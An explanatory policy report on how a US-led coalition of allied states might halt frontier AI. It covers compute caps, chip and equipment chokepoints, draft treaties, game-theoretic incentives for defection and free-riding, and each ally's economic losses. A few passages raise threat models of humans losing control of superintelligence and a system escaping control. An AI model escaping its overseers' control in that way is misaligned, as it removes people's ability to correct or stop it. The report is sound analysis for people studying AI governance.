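# Defection, free-riding and divergent interests among allies in a coalition to halt frontier AI

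## What an AI halt coalition would ask of its members

An AI halt coalition is a group of states that stop frontier AI development on their own territory and deny everyone else the means to continue it. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which companies train with very large amounts of computing power. Supporters of a halt hope to prevent superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, at least until someone knows how to build it safely. They mainly fear that humans would lose control of it, perhaps fatally. The United States is the obvious candidate to lead the coalition as its organiser and strongest member.

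No halt coalition exists as of December 2026. Some written proposals come close to one, and a coalition could build on the American-led export controls on chips.

### Why a halt works through chips

A halt is a binding stop to training and research that would push AI past an agreed limit. Existing models would keep running, and work on narrow AI such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars would continue. A bank that uses a chatbot today could keep it for years but would not get a more capable successor.

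The main proposals cap training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Ideally governments would cap what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but an inspector can estimate it from physical facts such as how many chips ran, how fast and for how long.

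*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes that one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, sustains just under 10¹⁵ operations per second in training. At that rate, sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. A data centre with 100,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. Coalition members can therefore tolerate small clusters but have to watch large ones, which are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

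AI chips are also very hard to make, which gives governments another point of control upstream. Nvidia designs the vast majority of them. TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the advanced logic chips at their core, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three manufacturers, while each controlled dual-use item in the nuclear trade has between 6 and 59 worldwide. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a stockpile helps a state only briefly. Chipmaking equipment is riskier to export, because a state that has it can make new chips for many years.

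Compute limits become less effective if research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take only 10²², which sixteen H100s could supply in a week. A serious halt therefore also restricts research into better training methods and chips, and this restriction is probably its most controversial feature.

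### The nearest written proposals

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that argues for stopping the race to superintelligence. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would have states ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and runs below 10²² would be unrestricted. Further training of models that predate the agreement could use no more than 10²³ FLOP.

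These thresholds are low. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and Belfield estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used twenty times that amount. Scher and colleagues set the thresholds low deliberately, because nobody knows at what scale the danger starts and because algorithms may improve despite the ban.

The MIRI draft also requires states, within 120 days, to place every cluster larger than sixteen H100s, or the equivalent, in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. A technical body would run the system under an Executive Council with two initial members, the United States and China. Each would hold a veto, and amendments would bind everyone once both agreed. A country such as Japan could recommend changes, raise complaints and request inspections, but it would have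 no vote unless the council expanded to include it.

In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not do much to advance superintelligence through ordinary use, so their draft concentrated on training. Coding agents have spread widely since then, so a halt that began now would probably also have to police what existing models do, which they expected to be harder and more invasive.

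In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group under Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that sets out its recommendations for governments. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, outlines it. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side can audit. Training continues under a ceiling on capability, which the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human minds and use those systems to work on making AI trustworthy. Superintelligence arrives around 2040. For most of its course, Plan A is a managed slowdown, which is much looser than a halt.

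The United States and China jointly lead both the MIRI draft and Plan A, so neither is a plan for an American alliance. In Plan A, other countries join later as what Astral Codex Ten calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". They follow the rules and receive data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth. The writer treats this as a nice gesture, reasoning that no other country could do much with AI anyway, and places the chip companies in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". The writer is assuming a lot about Taiwan and about the Netherlands, which makes machines that Taiwan's chipmaker TSMC needs.

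Two proposals from 2024 start from American alliances, though neither is for a halt. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which paired the promotion of nuclear technology with limits on its dangers. It proposes that the United States and its democratic allies use their lead in AI in a similar way.

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to develop safety standards and monitor compliance. A Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would cut off the best AI chips from any state that failed to comply. Belfield thinks only a small group would need to participate actively, because the key companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China.

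Belfield also sketches a US-led partnership in which allies and companies would pool money, chips, talent and energy to build frontier AI. He compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which partners are ranked in tiers by what they contribute and the United States has first access. The United States would probably make the decisions and notify or consult its allies, who could always leave. If it shut them out completely, Belfield thinks they might threaten to start their own project, although the East Asian allies' need for American protection weakens that threat.

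Belfield's partnership would build the frontier AI that a halt would forbid, but it is still a useful guide to what allies might want in return for cooperating, which is access to advanced chips for frontier training and for running models at scale. Under a halt, members could still use those chips to run existing models but not for frontier training, so they would get less in return for meeting greater demands.

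### Starting with allies

A US-led halt coalition would combine something like MIRI's prohibitions with something like Belfield's membership, which none of the four proposals does. Even the staged path that Scher and colleagues sketch starts with measures between Washington and Beijing, with other countries joining later. The case for starting with allies is that some of them already restrict chip exports alongside the United States, they hold most of the chokepoints, and an American president could approach them without first settling anything with China.

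If China did not sign, inspectors could not restrain it as they could a member, so the halt would depend on keeping China short of chips and chipmaking equipment. Much of that work would fall to the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

An allied halt that leaves out China can work only for a limited time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Allies could lengthen that time by denying China chips, but nobody can say by how much, since Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country. An allied halt therefore makes sense mainly as a first stage that gains time and bargaining power for a deal that includes China. If members stopped expecting that deal, they would have trouble justifying the sacrifice at home.

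MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) likens a halt to wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one between the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Hitler, and notes that such coalitions last only as long as the threat. It also distinguishes a halt, which stops everyone including the leader, from nonproliferation, which keeps a dangerous technology out of the wrong hands while others continue developing it. This distinction matters to allies because today's chip controls require Dutch or Korean firms to give up sales while American companies keep developing AI. A halt would restrict those firms further, but American companies would have to stop too.

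### What an ally would owe

With the MIRI draft as a guide, an ally's duties would look roughly like this:

- Stop its own frontier training. The government outlaws runs above the limit, restricts the research that feeds them and puts large clusters under supervision.
- Restrict exports. Officials refuse, by default, to license AI chips or chipmaking equipment for non-members. Under the MIRI draft even a sale of equipment between members needs the council's consensus, since the buyer might later leave.
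- Open its sites. Inspectors have continuous access to declared data centres, and the host must let them into a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's call.
- Help enforce the halt against others. This begins with sanctions and visa bans. At the far end the draft permits cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort, and members who take no part must at least not obstruct or retaliate.

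These duties would fall unevenly. A country with no frontier company gives up little by banning frontier training, while export rules would cut sales at ASML or the Korean memory makers. It is also unclear who would pay for the inspectors. Under the MIRI draft, members of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would fund the regular budget. An allied coalition would have to write its own rule.

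### Defection, free-riding and exceptions

Defection is a member's breach of its obligations. A member defects openly when it admits the breach, for example by telling its partners that it will license the export of lithography machines to a non-member because thousands of jobs depend on the order. It defects secretly when it pretends to comply, such as by declaring every data centre except one and training above the limit there.

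Free-riding means benefiting from the safety that others' restraint provides while carrying less than one's share of the burden. It need not break any rule. A country with no frontier lab to close could sign the agreement, then send no inspectors and find reasons to stay out of every round of sanctions. Belfield worries about a worse form, the "compute haven", a state that stays outside the coalition and attracts AI developers with lax rules, much as a tax haven attracts money.

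Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could grant exceptions to the halt by licensing training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses it considers safe. A hospital consortium with such a licence would be in compliance. These exceptions are a difficulty for the coalition because every government has an industry it would like to include.

Secret violations, open violations, free-riding and negotiated exceptions should be kept distinct because they call for different remedies. Scher and colleagues point out that methods for detecting secret violations do nothing to prevent open ones, for which they rely on export controls, sanctions and, as a last resort, force. None of these measures addresses a free-rider that has broken no rule, or a member that has bargained for a generous exception.

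### Where things stand in December 2026

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies called for a slowdown and made new commitments, which the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses. The White House was unenthusiastic. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) described the administration and its allies as isolated in insisting that American AI must accelerate without government ground rules. President Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which Gold says set him apart even from China's leader, Xi Jinping.

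On 29 September Trump nonetheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name? Executive Order Directs Agencies To Say 'Super Intelligence'* (November 2026) that the administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, the first deadline for carrying out the accord. Auditing a company's controls does not limit what it may train.

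The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November, requires little of the governments that signed it. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States and China did not sign.

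Neither the accord nor the Paris Call is a halt. The newest proposal comes closer. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). The proposal is addressed to OpenAI's competitors and does not bind any state.

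## Why a member that wants the halt may still break it or leave the cost to others

A government can want a halt and still prefer that other governments make the sacrifices. Safety from superintelligence would be a public good, because every country would benefit whether or not it had contributed, and one country's benefit would not reduce another's. A member deciding whether to comply therefore weighs everything it would give up against only the benefit to itself. Military alliances have the same problem, which economists have debated since the 1960s.

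### Who pays in an alliance

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, imagined two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same enemy and pay the same price for defence. Big Atlantis has more to protect, so alone it would buy, say, 100 units of defence, while Little Atlantis would buy 30. As allies, each benefits from the other's forces. Big Atlantis still buys 100 units, which is more than three times what Little Atlantis would have bought for itself, so Little Atlantis buys nothing. In practice, the small ally contributes something, though less than its share, because free protection leaves it richer and it will probably spend some of the gain on defence.

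The alliance as a whole also buys too little of the common forces, because each ally stops when another unit costs more than it is worth to that ally alone. The large ally bargains from a weak position because it values the common forces most, so it would hurt itself most by withholding its own.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested the idea on fourteen NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. The rank correlation between the size of a member's economy and the share it spent was 0.49, where 1 would mean the two rankings were identical. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, was an exception at 7.7 per cent, but it was also fighting an independence movement in Angola for reasons unrelated to NATO.

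Later studies give the finding less support. Plümper and Neumayer (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, report that later researchers put the correlation at only 0.32 for 1960 and 0.10 for 1975. Olson and Zeckhauser had found 0.64 for 1960 with other data, so the choice of figures matters. Plümper and Neumayer also object that the United States has military interests all over the world and would outspend Denmark even if NATO did not exist. They tested whether each smaller ally's spending growth between 1956 and 1988 kept up with American increases, or with Soviet increases when these were larger. All but one fell short, but the smallest allies fell no further short than the middle-sized ones. With Portugal excluded, nearness to the Soviet bloc predicted an ally's effort better than size did. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, compared 204 alliances formed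 between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of the combined economy free-ride.

Some small NATO members now spend a larger share of GDP on defence than the United States, reversing the old pattern. According to ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026), a survey by an Estonian research centre, Lithuania will spend 5.33 per cent of GDP on core defence this year, Estonia 5.11 and Latvia 4.92. The United States will spend a little over 3 per cent, though in dollars it still far outspends all the other allies combined.

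This evidence suggests that many members of a halt coalition would free-ride. Their size probably won't predict which ones, but how much they fear the threat is a better guide. The Baltic states, for example, spend heavily on defence because they border Russia. A country's location doesn't affect how much superintelligence threatens it, so a member's fear would depend on what its government believed about the danger.

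Olson and Zeckhauser thought appeals to fairness were pointless and divisive, but they found an arrangement that worked better. NATO paid for shared pipelines and depots by fixed percentages, so each ally bore part of the cost of every addition. Their figures for 1960 imply that the United States had 63 per cent of the members' combined national income and paid 74 per cent of their military budgets, but only 37 per cent of the cost of this shared infrastructure. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's success, since the facilities stood in Europe and eventually belonged to the host countries. Still, a halt coalition could fund its inspectors this way. Applying a formula to lost exports would be much harder, because they never pass through a common budget.

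### When one breach undoes everyone's restraint

Contributions to defence add up, so one ally can make up for another's shortfall. Plümper and Neumayer calculate that if Denmark had halved its military budget during the Cold War, NATO's total would have fallen by less than half a per cent, and the United States could have offset the loss by raising its own budget by a similarly small proportion. In a halt, by contrast, if one member secretly trained a superintelligence, the others could not make up for it with further restraint.

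A halt is what economists, including Scott Barrett, call a weakest-link good, because everyone gets only as much as the least careful participant provides. *Public Good Agreements under the Weakest-link Technology* (Caparrós and Finus, 2016) traces the standard illustration to the 1980s. Neighbours build a set of dykes, and the flood comes in over the lowest one, however high the rest are. MIRI accepts the same logic for countries outside its proposed agreement, where a single reckless project could cancel out the caution of every member. A reckless project inside a member country would have the same effect.

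In a military alliance, when one member neglects its army, the others have some reason to strengthen theirs. But a member of a halt coalition that expects another to break the halt has a reason to break the halt too, because its own sacrifice starts to look wasted. Suspicion alone could end the agreement, even among governments that would all have complied if they had trusted each other.

A real halt would only partly fit this description, since most breaches would make a catastrophe somewhat more likely without causing one. A breach by a small economy can also do more harm than one by a larger country. One Dutch licence to export chipmaking equipment might let a non-member make chips for years, while a large country with few chips could ignore the training limit with little effect.

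A member that wants the halt can still lose by complying. In an example with invented numbers, eight members would each lose 100 in a catastrophe. One of them, a small country, gives up 3 by restraining itself, which lowers the probability of the catastrophe by 0.005 and so reduces its own expected loss by only 0.5.

- The small member gains 0.005 × 100 = 0.5 from its restraint and pays 3. It is 2.5 worse off, so it defects.
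- The other seven gain 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 if it complies.
- The eight together gain 4 for a cost of 3, so all of them could be better off if it complied.

A side payment of more than 2.5 would persuade the small member to comply, and the other seven should be willing to pay up to 3.5 between them. If they pay 3, the small member ends up 0.5 better off, and so do the other seven combined. Designing such payments, and stopping members from exaggerating their costs to get them, is a separate problem.

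In the same example, if the small member's restraint lowered the probability by 0.04 instead of 0.005, it would gain 4 and give up 3, so it would comply without being paid. The break-even point is 0.03. A member that knows its breach could be decisive therefore has a strong selfish reason not to commit it. The temptation is greatest for breaches that look minor to the government concerned, such as a licence for an older machine or a cluster that officials are slow to declare, but several of these together could still end the halt.

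### Patience and the delay before detection

Governments deal with each other year after year, so a member that cheats today may be worse off later. Game theorists have a standard condition for when that prospect is enough to deter cheating. Let R be what a member receives in each period while everyone complies, T the larger amount it receives while cheating undetected, and P the smaller amount it receives once the others find out and stop cooperating. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit received next period, and is higher for a more patient member.

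If the others need k periods to detect the breach, the cheat collects T for k periods and P from then on. Averaged over time with later payoffs discounted, cheating is worth (1 − δ^k)T + δ^k P, against R for complying. Compliance is at least as good when

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. δ must then be at least 0.50 if detection takes one period, 0.71 if it takes two, and 0.84 if it takes four. The slower the detection, the more patient a member must be, and a government facing an election may not be patient enough. How quickly inspectors could find a breach is a technical question for later.

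The condition is harder to meet with numbers from the eight-member example. If all eight were in the small member's position, each would gain 1 compared with no halt if everyone complied, and 3.5 if it alone cheated. The required δ would then be 0.71 even if cheating were detected after one period, and 0.85 if detection took two.

The condition also assumes that the other members will carry out the punishment. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) raises this problem in a review of environmental treaties from the early 1990s that draws on Barrett's models. In its example, a discount factor of one half is enough to sustain full cooperation among any number of countries if they respond to a single breach by never cooperating again. But after a breach, they would all do better to forgive it and resume cooperating. Every member can foresee this, so the threat is not credible.

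A halt makes the threat of punishment weaker still. The natural punishment for breaking a halt is to end it, and the members who would have to end it are the ones who fear superintelligence. Few governments would believe that the United States would resume frontier training because South Korea had sold memory chips to a forbidden buyer. The coalition would need a punishment that hurts the member that cheated without releasing everyone else from the halt.

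Patience does not deter cheating if one breach wins decisively. The formula assumes that the cheat receives P for the rest of the game. But if the cheat builds superintelligence before anyone notices, keeps control of it, and gains an irreversible advantage, the others cannot punish it afterwards. If the lasting prize is worth more to the cheat than R, it prefers to cheat at every value of δ, and a patient government is more tempted than an impatient one because it puts more weight on the years of dominance. If the system escapes control, nobody is left to punish the cheat. MIRI expects that a state confident of reaching superintelligence first might race to build it, and that others, unsure whether they could stop that state, might abandon the halt and race as well.

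The repeated game fits some kinds of defection much better than others. Exporters make sales over many years, and partners can respond to each one, although they cannot easily get back a machine already delivered. A secret project to build superintelligence might need to succeed only once, so the coalition has to rely on finding it in time or making it too hard to start.

### Treaties that nobody can enforce

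No court can compel a sovereign state to stay in a treaty. In 1994, Barrett asked which environmental agreements could last without such compulsion. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining, and found that wide participation tends to last only when the agreement adds little to what countries would have done alone.

FAO works through one of his models with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Without an agreement, their combined benefit is 38,000. If all ten cooperate fully, it is 200,000, or 20,000 each. But a country that leaves the full agreement saves its own costs while the other nine keep cutting pollution, and its benefit rises to 32,600. Others have the same reason to leave, and they do so until three remain. A fourth country would get a benefit of 5,600 by joining those three and 6,200 by staying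 out. The three-country agreement raises the combined benefit by 19,200 to 57,200, which is less than an eighth of the 162,000 gain from full cooperation.

When a member leaves in this model, the others punish it by reducing their own efforts. In a large coalition the punishment is mild, because one departure barely changes how much effort is in the others' interest. In another set of simulations, about rich countries paying to conserve biodiversity, full cooperation could hold among 23 countries when the total gain from it was 1.7, but among only three when it was 1,823.

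The undemanding Paris Call is the kind of agreement this theory would predict. A halt would require far more. One advantage is that few countries control the supply chain, and small groups have better prospects according to FAO's review. The review's closing chapter, *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, gives the example of the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which succeeded with four members.

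These results should not be applied directly to a halt, because the pollution model adds up every country's effort. Caparrós and Finus reached different conclusions for weakest-link agreements, in which the country that does least sets the level for everyone. If all countries are alike, they need no treaty, since none gains by doing less than the rest. If they differ, cooperation fails unless the others pay the least interested country to do more. With well-designed payments, even an agreement among all countries can be stable. That is encouraging for a halt coalition, whose members would differ a great deal, provided those with most at stake are willing to pay the reluctant ones.

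In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) proposed penalties instead. He calculated that countries left to themselves would set carbon prices at about 12 per cent of the efficient level, and that without outside penalties the only stable coalitions in his simple model had two or three members. He then modelled a club whose members would agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the club. A relatively low tariff was enough to bring high participation at carbon prices of up to $50 per ton.

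Nordhaus calls the tariff an external penalty because it comes from trade rather than the climate. This makes the threat credible, since members can tax an outsider's goods without polluting more. But the tariff has limits even in his own modelling. In early results from a 2014 lecture, which IIASA's *William Nordhaus a new model for climate treaties* (2014) summarises, most regions joined at $25 or $50 per ton, but fewer did at $75 to $100. A club that demands more of its members needs harsher penalties, and a halt would demand a lot.

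Under MIRI's plan, the coalition would treat countries that stay outside much as a club treats non-members. Members would withhold chips from them and ban imports of their AI services, while countries that joined could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes. MIRI also expects small countries to hesitate because monitoring would be expensive relative to their economies, and would have the founding powers do most of the monitoring at first. In effect, MIRI accepts the unequal burden that Olson and Zeckhauser described.

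The coalition would have trouble meeting one of Nordhaus's conditions, that members can exclude or penalise outsiders without much harm to themselves. Refusing chips to a country that only buys them may be affordable, depending on the revenue at stake. Shutting out the Netherlands or Taiwan would hurt the coalition more, because it needs the equipment and factories there. Club penalties would therefore work worst against the members whose defection would do the most damage. Members also can't penalise a secret breach until someone discovers it.

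A coalition can ask less of some members by having two levels of membership. *Tiered Climate Clubs* (Iverson 2024) models an inner group, the United States and the European Union, that sets a high carbon price, while other countries must charge a fixed fraction of it or face tariffs. In the model, emissions cuts are four and a half times as large as without coordination. A halt coalition could copy this for budgets and perhaps for sanctions, but it could hardly do so for the training limit, because if a second tier were allowed to train larger models, the halt would be only as strict as that tier's limit.

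### If superintelligence would kill everyone

Supporters of a halt reply that pollution and free-riding on defence are profitable but nobody profits from extinction, so a government that believed superintelligence would kill everyone would not want to build it. MIRI, continuing its comparison with the alliance against Hitler, points out that the Second World War at its peak cost the United States more than 40 per cent of its annual GDP. Olson and Zeckhauser give this some support, because they made an exception for all-out war and extreme insecurity, when allies may not cut back as their partners do more. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American help grew.

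Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a way to test the argument. They model two major powers that have agreed to restrain AI. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each. If one cheats, a race follows, which ends in catastrophe with probability P(doom). Winning the race safely is worth U(W), and the side that cheats first has a chance P(W|D) of being the winner, provided there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Neither side wants to cheat if

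U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

If P(doom) is 1, the left-hand side is 0 and nobody cheats, so the reply is right in that case. A lower P(doom) makes cheating more attractive. Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 as a plausible value for winning and 10 per cent as a plausible chance of catastrophe. The agreement then holds as long as the first to cheat has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56 per cent, and a modest head start could give a cheater better odds than that.

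Fear of catastrophe alone deters even a government sure of winning the race only if P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1/U(W), where U(W) is the value of the prize. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(W), which does not follow from their inequality.) The threshold is one in three for a prize worth 1.5, 50 per cent for a prize worth 2, and 90 per cent for a prize worth 10. Aarne and Petrie think a government that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size might put the prize anywhere between 2 and 10. They also admit that most states would rather lose to a human rival than die. The model leaves out this preference, which makes racing more attractive.

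The belief must therefore be strong, and both sides must hold it. A government convinced that superintelligence is fatal gains little from its own restraint if a rival thinks the risk is 5 per cent and the rewards enormous. MIRI describes a plausible future in which either the United States or China is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, the other has enough doubt to give it pause, and the remaining states range from supportive to hostile. The White House of 2026 wants American AI to accelerate and has not yet reached even the less convinced power's level of doubt.

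Most allies would be tempted to save money and let others do the work, rather than to try to win a race to superintelligence. Belgium, for example, has almost no chance of winning, so Aarne and Petrie's condition holds for it whatever it believes. Believing in extinction reduces the temptation to free-ride less than one might expect. In the eight-member example, a government that feared catastrophe more would put its loss above 100, but that loss would have to exceed 600 before reducing the probability of catastrophe by 0.005 was worth a cost of 3. A Dutch minister could be certain that superintelligence would be fatal and still doubt that one more export licence would bring it noticeably closer.

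## What each ally would lose: chips, equipment, cloud and data centres

That licence is also worth money to the Dutch government. Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, reports that the AI boom helped ASML earn a net profit of €5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from €2.1 billion a year earlier. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. Dutch, Taiwanese and Korean companies would bear much of this cost.

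Allies would also lose different kinds of things. The Netherlands and South Korea would lose sales. The Gulf states would own data centres sized for a boom that had ended. Most of Europe, which mainly buys AI, would lose future productivity gains. Some countries might even benefit, because a halt would stop the United States from increasing its lead over them.

### From a training ban to lost sales

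A halt would not end demand for AI chips, because people could keep using existing models. In *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview from July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo says that AI frozen at today's abilities would still change the economy as much as the internet did, over about twenty years.

It is hard to say how much of today's demand would remain under a halt, because customers can use the same chip to train a model or to run one, and neither ASML nor TSMC reports the split. Every estimate below therefore depends on an assumption about how far sales would fall.

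Much of the money for chips and equipment comes from a few American companies. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the expected capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle above $700 billion this year, much of it on AI. Their orders for AI processors bring revenue to TSMC and the Korean memory makers, which in turn buy machines from ASML and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron. The American companies are doing some of this spending because they expect demand for models that do not exist yet, so a halt would probably cut it quickly.

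The cut in sales would be deeper further up the supply chain. Suppose a chipmaker with 100 machines orders 25 a year, 5 to replace old ones and 20 to keep up with growing demand. If demand stops growing, it still sells as many chips as before but orders only 5 machines a year, so its supplier's sales fall by 80 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the same effect is why ASML could suffer badly from a halt that left every existing model running.

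### The suppliers

**The Netherlands.** ASML expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高*, 2026). The midpoint is about 36 per cent above 2025 sales, which implies that those were about €33 billion. If a halt only took ASML back to that level, it would lose about €12 billion a year in sales, equal to roughly 1 per cent of Dutch GDP.

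An allied halt without China would cost more, because ASML would also lose its Chinese customers. At the start of the year it expected them to provide about a fifth of its sales. Taking a fifth off the 2025 level as well brings the loss to about €18 billion, or 1.5 per cent of GDP. The Dutch economy would lose somewhat less, since part of each machine's price goes to foreign suppliers such as Zeiss, the German company that makes the mirrors.

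ASML's income from servicing machines that customers already own looks safer, but only part of it would survive. This business brought in €3.29 billion in the third quarter, 28 per cent of the total, according to 金融界's *ASML三季度净销售额创单季新高* (2026), and ASML expects it to grow by about half in 2026. The machines need maintenance whatever the chips are for. However, chipmakers are also buying a lot of upgrades that get more output from each machine, and they would have less reason to buy them if demand levelled off.

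A halt would also cost more the longer governments wait. ASML had planned to raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and perhaps by another 30 per cent in 2028, and Gore-Langton reports that demand is outpacing those plans. trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) reports that some customers already want to place orders for 2029 and 2030, and that ASML is Europe's most valuable listed company. A fall in its share price would therefore hurt savers and pension funds well beyond the Netherlands.

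**Taiwan.** TSMC had sales of about $122 billion in 2025 and told investors that a high-teens percentage came from AI processors. That is around $22 billion, or 2.5 per cent of Taiwan's GDP, and it has probably grown since. Under a halt, TSMC would keep its phone and computer business and still make some processors for companies that run existing models. If TSMC lost half of its AI processor sales, Taiwan would lose a little over 1 per cent of GDP.

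A halt could also worry Taiwan for security reasons. Many Taiwanese hope the world's dependence on their chip factories gives the United States a reason to defend the island against China. If a halt made those factories less important, Taiwan might want a firmer American promise of protection in return.

**South Korea.** SK hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. In 2025, South Korea exported roughly $173 billion worth of chips of all kinds, which was about a quarter of its exports and 9 per cent of GDP. If a halt cut those chip exports by a fifth, the lost sales would equal nearly 2 per cent of GDP.

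A fall of that size is plausible because AI also affects the price of ordinary memory. Factories that make high-bandwidth memory have less capacity to make memory for phones and laptops, which raises the price of both kinds. A halt would lower both prices.

Koreans also know how much they have gained from the boom. The National (2026) describes a fierce debate in June, after the president's policy chief suggested an "AI dividend" that would give citizens a share of the gains from AI and semiconductors. After raising that hope, the government would find it hard to explain why it had agreed to give up part of those gains.

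**Japan.** Japanese firms sell roughly ¥5 trillion of chipmaking equipment a year, a little under 1 per cent of GDP, and are major suppliers of wafers and specialised chemicals. If equipment sales fell by a quarter, Japan would lose about 0.2 per cent of GDP, which its economy is large and varied enough to absorb.

Its other losses are more concentrated. SoftBank, the Tokyo investment group, has committed more than $60 billion to OpenAI, whose value depends heavily on future models. The government has put more than ¥1.7 trillion (about $11 billion) behind Rapidus, a new company that hopes to make chips as advanced as TSMC's. Rapidus would struggle to catch up if a halt restricted research into better chips.

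Japan is also starting to build large models of its own. Noetra, a venture with 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories and plans a cluster of about 27,500 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips, according to Brookings. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100, the cluster would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten hours. Noetra would have to accept much smaller models or ask for an exception.

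### Hosts and investors

The Gulf states have little chip industry to protect, but they are investing heavily in data centres. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* examines the deals President Trump announced in the region in May 2025. The United Arab Emirates would reportedly be able to buy 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, the Emirati national champion in AI, and the rest to American companies operating in the country. G42 and its American partners would build a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with enough power for up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips. Filling it at 500,000 chips a year would take five years. Saudi Arabia would get around one gigawatt, beginning with an order for 18,000 chips.

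A gigawatt of AI data centre costs very roughly $40 billion, including the chips. At that price, the full Abu Dhabi campus would cost $200 billion, more than a third of the Emirates' annual GDP, although American companies would pay for a large part of it. The Saudi gigawatt would cost about 3 per cent of Saudi GDP.

Under a halt, the owners of these data centres could still run existing models for customers in Europe, Africa and Asia, and would do so as long as the income covered electricity and staff. But they might never recover the construction costs. An unnamed American official expected the Emirates to have the world's most powerful training facility in 2029, and a halt would remove the need for one. A government would lose most if the halt came just after it had finished paying for a campus, since one that has only been announced can still be scaled down.

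The Gulf's sovereign funds are exposed too. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor, has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Stakes like these would lose value as soon as a government announced a credible halt, long before any data centre went unused.

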